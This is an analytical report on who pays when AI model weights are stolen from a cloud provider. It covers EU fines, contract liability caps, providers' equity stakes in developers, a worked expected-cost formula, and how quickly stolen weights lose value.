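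The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, requires them to report a theft of weights within five days. The Act also makes the developer responsible for protecting the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A developer could therefore face a fine for weak security in a building that another company runs.

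The developer could try to recover such a fine from the provider. OpenAI's contract counts fines owed to "a state or federal governmental agency" as direct damages, which makes them easier to claim. That wording fits an American regulator better than the European Commission.

A host can itself be fined under a separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, which requires cloud and data-centre companies to keep their systems secure and report significant incidents, whether or not personal data is involved. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two percent of Amazon's turnover is more than $10 billion, but regulators rarely go near the maximum. The British fine on LastPass, for example, was at most about 7 percent of the maximum under British law. To fine a host, an EU regulator would need authority over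 it and proof that its security fell short.

US regulators would have fewer grounds to act. The SEC could act if the provider misled its investors, as it did against Blackbaud, and the FTC could act if the provider deceived its customers about security. Neither has a general power to fine a company for losing another company's trade secrets.

The public might hear nothing about the theft. Meta's contract with CoreWeave bars CoreWeave from telling anyone else, including regulators, about a breach of Meta's data unless Meta approves or the law requires it. Other developers using the same provider might therefore not learn that its security had failed.

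### Losses through shares in the developer

Some providers would lose money even without a lawsuit or fine, because they own part of the developer. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, according to Lichtenberg. Each 1 percent fall in the share price caused by a theft would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion and Google about $1.5 billion.

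Amazon's full exposure is larger because it also holds Anthropic notes that it could convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. At the offer price, the extra shares would be worth about $128 billion, so a 1 percent fall could cost Amazon up to $2.9 billion in all. But the notes are hard to value, and Amazon's and Anthropic's figures for them differ by $15.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

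These would be paper losses, but they would probably show up in Amazon's results. From January to September 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies. Most of that gain came from Anthropic, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would reverse some of it.

A shareholder's loss is part of the developer's loss, so adding the two in a loss ledger would count the same loss twice. If a theft made Anthropic worth $10 billion less, its shareholders would together bear that $10 billion, and Amazon's current shares would account for about $1.5 billion of it.

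Owning part of the customer also makes a damages award slightly cheaper for the provider. If Amazon paid Anthropic $1 billion, Anthropic would be worth about $1 billion more, and Amazon's 14.6 percent stake would gain about $146 million. Leaving aside tax and the notes, Amazon's net cost would be about $854 million.

Any loss Amazon and Google took on their Anthropic shares would not depend on who was at fault. If thieves copied Claude's weights from Google's systems, Amazon would lose as much on its shares as if they had copied them from its own. Nobody would have to prove where the copy was made, and no liability cap or release would reduce the loss. This gives both companies a reason to protect the weights even if their contracts excuse them from paying anything. The strength of that reason depends on how much a theft would move Anthropic's share price, and earlier cases vary. Okta's shares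 fell about 11 percent on the day it disclosed its second theft, while Microsoft's rose over the year in which it lost its key.

Microsoft has a similar interest in OpenAI. It held roughly 27 percent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, though any shares issued to others since then would have reduced that percentage. OpenAI has no public share price, so a loss would take longer to appear and be easier to dispute.

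In March 2025 CoreWeave agreed to issue $350 million of its stock to OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025), so here the customer may own part of the cloud provider rather than the reverse. If OpenAI still holds the stock, a successful suit against CoreWeave would reduce its value. That would probably have little effect on whether OpenAI sued, since its contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025).

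### Why the precedents may understate the exposure

No provider in the earlier cases is known to have paid a business customer more than a modest sum. There are good reasons to think an AI developer would recover more.

AI developers' cloud contracts are much larger than Blackbaud's, so even an ordinary liability cap could allow a large claim. Blackbaud's contract limited most customers' claims to $25,000. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, and a cap of twelve months' fees, as in AWS's standard terms, could be about that much. But the standard cap counts only fees for the service that gave rise to the claim. If thieves took the weights from a storage service, Amazon could argue that only the storage fees counted, which would be a small part of the total.

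The developer could also afford to sue. Most of Blackbaud's customers had too little at stake to sue alone, and the insurers that sued in their place needed years and an appeal to get past the first stage. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before it raised any money from its listing. It could sue without other claimants or a certified class, and it would not have to settle early because it couldn't pay for expert witnesses.

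Developers have also negotiated better terms. Delta and the insurers of Blackbaud's customers had to argue that the law should override the limits in a contract, whereas OpenAI's contract expressly removes the cap for gross negligence. It also treats losses from some disclosures as direct damages, which avoids the dispute over consequential losses that could still defeat the claim against Blackbaud. Disputes go to New York courts, where filings are normally public, rather than to private arbitration, as under Snowflake's terms. A provider that feared what its internal records would reveal might pay a large sum to keep them out of court.

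These arguments are convincing for a provider with a contract like OpenAI's, but Meta's contract shows that they do not apply to every large customer. Meta could afford excellent lawyers and had plenty of business to offer, yet it accepted a cap on claims for a security breach and an exclusion of lost profits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more bargaining power than CoreWeave, so they may have conceded less to Anthropic and OpenAI than CoreWeave did. Under AWS's standard terms, the exclusion of "the value of your content" could reduce a claim for stolen weights to the cost of investigating the theft, however high the cap.

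Even without a cap on liability, a developer can recover no more than the provider can pay. Amazon and Google could pay many billions of dollars. CoreWeave is much smaller, and a large award might bankrupt it while the developer was still using its machines.

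## A worked estimate of the provider's exposure

The largest published cost to a provider so far is the $128 million that Blackbaud's shareholders bore from the 2020 attack. A theft of model weights could cost an AI developer hundreds of times as much, but no public case has yet established the cost of such a theft. A simple formula can still show which facts would determine the provider's share.

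### Known payments so far

| Incident | Known cost | Known cost to the provider | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | No total | No payment to victims | Victims' costs; Microsoft's spending on repairs, free logs and security |
| Capital One on AWS, 2019 | $367 million, including a Canadian settlement that needed court approval | None | Amazon's legal costs; any private payment to the bank |
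| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | $41.5 million in settlements | None | Customers' other costs; Snowflake's legal costs; open claims |
| Blackbaud, 2020 | $178 million | $128 million after insurance | Customers' unreimbursed costs |
| RSA, 2011 | About $90 million, estimated | All of it | Customers' staff time |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | About $4 million to its parent | Its whole business | Costs to the Dutch government and website owners |
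| LastPass, 2022 | About $185 million in linked cryptocurrency thefts, plus a British fine | $13 million to $29 million, if the US settlement took effect | Other thefts; LastPass's repair and legal costs |

The known costs fell on different parties, so adding up the column would produce a meaningless total. Capital One's are mostly the customer's costs, Blackbaud's are the provider's own, and LastPass's are mostly its users' losses.

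Seven incidents are too few to estimate how often providers pay. No public document shows Amazon, Microsoft or Snowflake compensating anyone for these thefts. But even if large cloud providers paid in half of such cases, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing no payment in three incidents.

The incidents are also far from a random sample, because they exclude unpublicized settlements and undetected thefts. Several claims are still open, and none of the incidents involved model weights. The table therefore supports a range of outcomes, from no known payment to the loss of the whole company, but not a percentage to apply to the next theft.

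### The formula

Suppose a theft of weights has become known and the evidence points to one provider. The provider's expected cost, meaning the average over many such thefts, is:

**E = a[(1 − q) · min(L, K) + q · S] + F + R + s · D**

The values below are invented, and the money is in billions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that the developer's claim succeeds | 0.2 |
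| q | Chance that the liability cap is then set aside | 0.05 |
| L | Loss the developer can prove and the contract lets it claim | 50 |
| K | Liability cap | 10 |
| S | Payment if there is no cap | 25 |
| F | Fines | 0 |
| R | The provider's own repair costs | 1 |
| s | The provider's stake in the developer | 0.1 |
| D | Fall in the developer's value | 100 |

The term min(L, K) is the smaller of the provable loss and the cap. A private settlement counts as a successful claim, so the value of a is higher than the chance of winning at trial. If the contract excludes lost profits, L is lower but K does not change. S is lower than L here because a developer might settle for half its provable loss even without a cap, but S should never be higher than L.

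The formula leaves out insurance, which would reduce the provider's cost, and the business the provider would lose if customers left. If a developer ended a $100 billion contract, that loss would be larger than most of the terms in the formula.

### The worked example

If the claim succeeds and the cap holds, the provider pays the full $10 billion cap, because the provable loss is $50 billion. If the claim succeeds and the cap fails, it pays $25 billion. With a 95 percent chance that the cap holds, the expected payment on a successful claim is $10.75 billion. The claim has a one-in-five chance of success, so its expected cost is $2.15 billion. Adding $1 billion for repairs brings the total to $3.15 billion.

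The provider also owns a tenth of a developer that has lost $100 billion in value, so its stake loses $10 billion. This brings its total expected cost to $13.15 billion, compared with $3.15 billion for a provider with no stake.

The $2.15 billion in damages is an average across three outcomes. Under these inputs, the provider would pay the developer nothing in 80 percent of cases, $10 billion in 19 percent, and $25 billion in 1 percent. A large company can treat the average as a cost of doing business, but a small one has to consider whether it could survive the worst case.

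With a cap of $0.5 billion and everything else unchanged, claims and repairs fall to $1.345 billion. Expected damages are now only $0.345 billion, mostly from the 1 percent chance of a $25 billion payment. Evidence of gross negligence is therefore a much greater threat to a provider with a small cap than an ordinary breach of contract.

### Which inputs matter

| Change from the invented values | Claims and repairs | Loss on stake | Total |
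|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 | 10 | 13.15 |
| a = 0.05 | 1.54 | 10 | 11.54 |
| a = 0.5 | 6.38 | 10 | 16.38 |
| q = 0 | 3.00 | 10 | 13.00 |
| q = 0.25 | 3.75 | 10 | 13.75 |
| K = 0.5 | 1.345 | 10 | 11.345 |
| K = 0.5 and q = 0.25 | 2.325 | 10 | 12.325 |
| D = 20 | 3.15 | 2 | 5.15 |
| D = 300 | 3.15 | 30 | 33.15 |
| s = 0 | 3.15 | 0 | 3.15 |

Among the legal inputs, the size of the cap matters more than q, the chance of defeating it. Raising q from 5 percent to 25 percent would be a major success for the developer's lawyers but would add only $0.6 billion to the expected cost. Reducing the cap from $10 billion to $0.5 billion lowers that cost by $1.8 billion. To make up for the smaller cap, the developer would need a 42 percent chance of having it set aside, and no public ruling on these contracts suggests a chance that high.

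The exception is a, the chance that any claim succeeds. Expected damages are proportional to a, and under the larger cap they change by about $1.1 billion for every ten percentage points. The disputes over proof therefore affect expected damages more than the dispute over gross negligence does. A developer that can show where the thief made the copy and which promised safeguard was missing could easily double the value of its claim.

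Whether a cap is large depends mostly on how the contract defines it. *Our latest work*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A fixed cap of $0.5 billion would have exceeded the 2023 total but equalled less than five days' spending at the third-quarter 2026 rate. A cap of twelve months' fees would have grown with the bill, although Anthropic divides its spending among several suppliers and each contract would count only its own part.

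The same twelve-month clause could produce either invented cap, $10 billion if it counts all of a large developer's fees or $0.5 billion if it counts only storage fees. A few words about which fees count could therefore change the result as much as a fixed cap would.

For a provider that owns part of the developer, D can outweigh everything else. With a 10 percent stake, the loss on the shares exceeds the expected damages once the developer's value falls by more than $21.5 billion, about 2 percent of Anthropic's value at its offer price. The invented fall of $100 billion is about 9 percent of that value, slightly less than the 11 percent that Okta's shares lost in a day. A part-owner could therefore quite plausibly lose more on its shares than in damages.

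This comparison holds only if the fall in value lasts. Shares often drop on bad news and recover within weeks, and a provider that doesn't sell before they recover loses nothing. A 2 percent fall is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights lose value partly because developers keep finding cheaper ways to do what the model does. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year when a capability is new and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Weights worth stealing would usually be new, so the faster rate is more relevant to them.

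The estimate covers the price of using a model, not the cost of training one, and it varies by task. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate estimates of 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another.

Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs $4 in computing. A thief with the weights and equally efficient machines saves $6 per task. If the market price of the same capability falls 13-fold a year, it drops below $4 in a little over four months. After that, buying the service from someone else would cost the thief less than running the stolen model.

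A similar calculation puts an upper limit on the developer's lost sales. If revenue from a capability falls steadily by a constant factor each year, its remaining revenue equals current yearly revenue divided by the natural logarithm of that factor. The logarithm of 13 is about 2.56, so the remaining revenue is less than five months of current sales.

| Yearly fall in price | Months until buying is cheaper than running the stolen copy | Remaining revenue, in months of current sales |
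|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| 4.7-fold | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 13-fold | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 75-fold | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year. At the 13-fold rate, a theft that destroyed every sale of its current models would cost it about $27 billion in revenue. Damages would cover lost profit, which is less than lost revenue, and a real theft would eliminate only some of those sales. The invented L of $50 billion therefore looks high for a commercial loss.

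The 13-fold rate may exaggerate the decline in L. Customers buy more as prices fall, so revenue need not shrink as fast as price. If volume tripled each year, the $27 billion would become about $46 billion. The thief can also benefit from some of the same progress by running the copy on newer chips with better software. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's estimate, Nils H. Lehr objected that AI companies' investors subsidise users, so part of the fall in price may not be a fall in cost. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to what customers pay for.

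A second estimate comes from how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. Once a free model matches the stolen one, the thief has little that other people lack. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index and found on 3 December that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters for customers that avoid Chinese models.

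Most other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026 onward, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen.

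Four months of Anthropic's revenue is about $23 billion, close to the estimate based on falling prices. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods depend on benchmark scores and could both be wrong for the same reason. Nine months of revenue would be $51 billion.

All these lags start from a model's public release. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If thieves took a model six months before its planned release, they would have six more months before a free equivalent appeared, and the developer could also lose the launch.

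Free open-weight models also affect how many customers a stolen copy could take. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while these models were only months behind, so most of its customers evidently want more than a model of roughly equal ability. Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers keep making each level of performance cheaper. The same argument applies to a thief who tries to sell access to an older model.

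None of this changes the worked example much unless L falls a long way. With a cap of $10 billion, the provider's expected cost is the same whether the provable loss is $50 billion or $27 billion, since both are above the cap and S can stay at $25 billion. If L is only $2 billion, S can be no higher than that, and expected damages drop from $2.15 billion to $0.4 billion. Rapid depreciation is therefore a useful argument for a provider with a large cap. It is less useful with a cap of $0.5 billion, which already removes most of the exposure.

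D is harder to estimate from price trends. A developer's market value depends mostly on profits from models it has not built yet, and a thief cannot copy those models. If the theft cost the developer only its sales of current models, D should be no more than about $27 billion based on the figures above, and a 10 percent stake would lose up to $2.7 billion, still slightly more than the expected damages.

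D could reach $100 billion only if investors thought the theft had damaged the developer's future. They might expect corporate customers to leave, governments to impose costly security rules, or a rival to use the weights to catch up permanently. These fears could be justified, but they are difficult to prove in court, so a developer could suffer a large D and recover very little of it.

### The developer's loss and harm to the public

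With the original inputs, the developer's owners lose $100 billion and recover an average of $2.15 billion. In four cases out of five they recover nothing. Even if the cap fails, the $25 billion payment covers only a quarter of the loss.

A provider without a stake bears about 3 percent of the $101 billion combined loss, which includes its repairs. A provider with a 10 percent stake bears about 13 percent, after subtracting the tenth of any damages that returns to it through its shares. The $10 billion it loses on the stake is already part of the $100 billion.

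The formula has no term for harm to anyone else. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards from openly released weights and run copies where nobody monitors them. A thief could do the same with the stolen weights of a more capable model.

A theft causes harm only through what the thief can do earlier or better than someone with a free model, and free models can already do a good deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM 5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

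A theft of the leading model would therefore let criminals or spies use its hacking abilities without restrictions about half a year earlier than they otherwise could. Defenders need that time, which AISI describes as a period when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. The average lag also understates the danger just after a sudden advance. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has measured in April 2026, from two closed models, and cautioned that its measured lag does not predict when open models will match them.

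The public's loss could be much larger than the developer's, but it hardly affects what the provider pays. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of taking weights from a provider, and investigators have a 50 percent chance of tracing such a theft to it. The expected cost of claims and repairs is then about $32 million a year. If every theft became known, a 10 percent stake in the developer would add $200 million a year to the provider's expected loss. If a theft did $200 billion of damage to the public, also an invented figure, the expected public loss would be $4 billion a year. A provider that considered only its own exposure could justify spending up to $32 million a year to eliminate the risk, or $232 million if it owned the stake.
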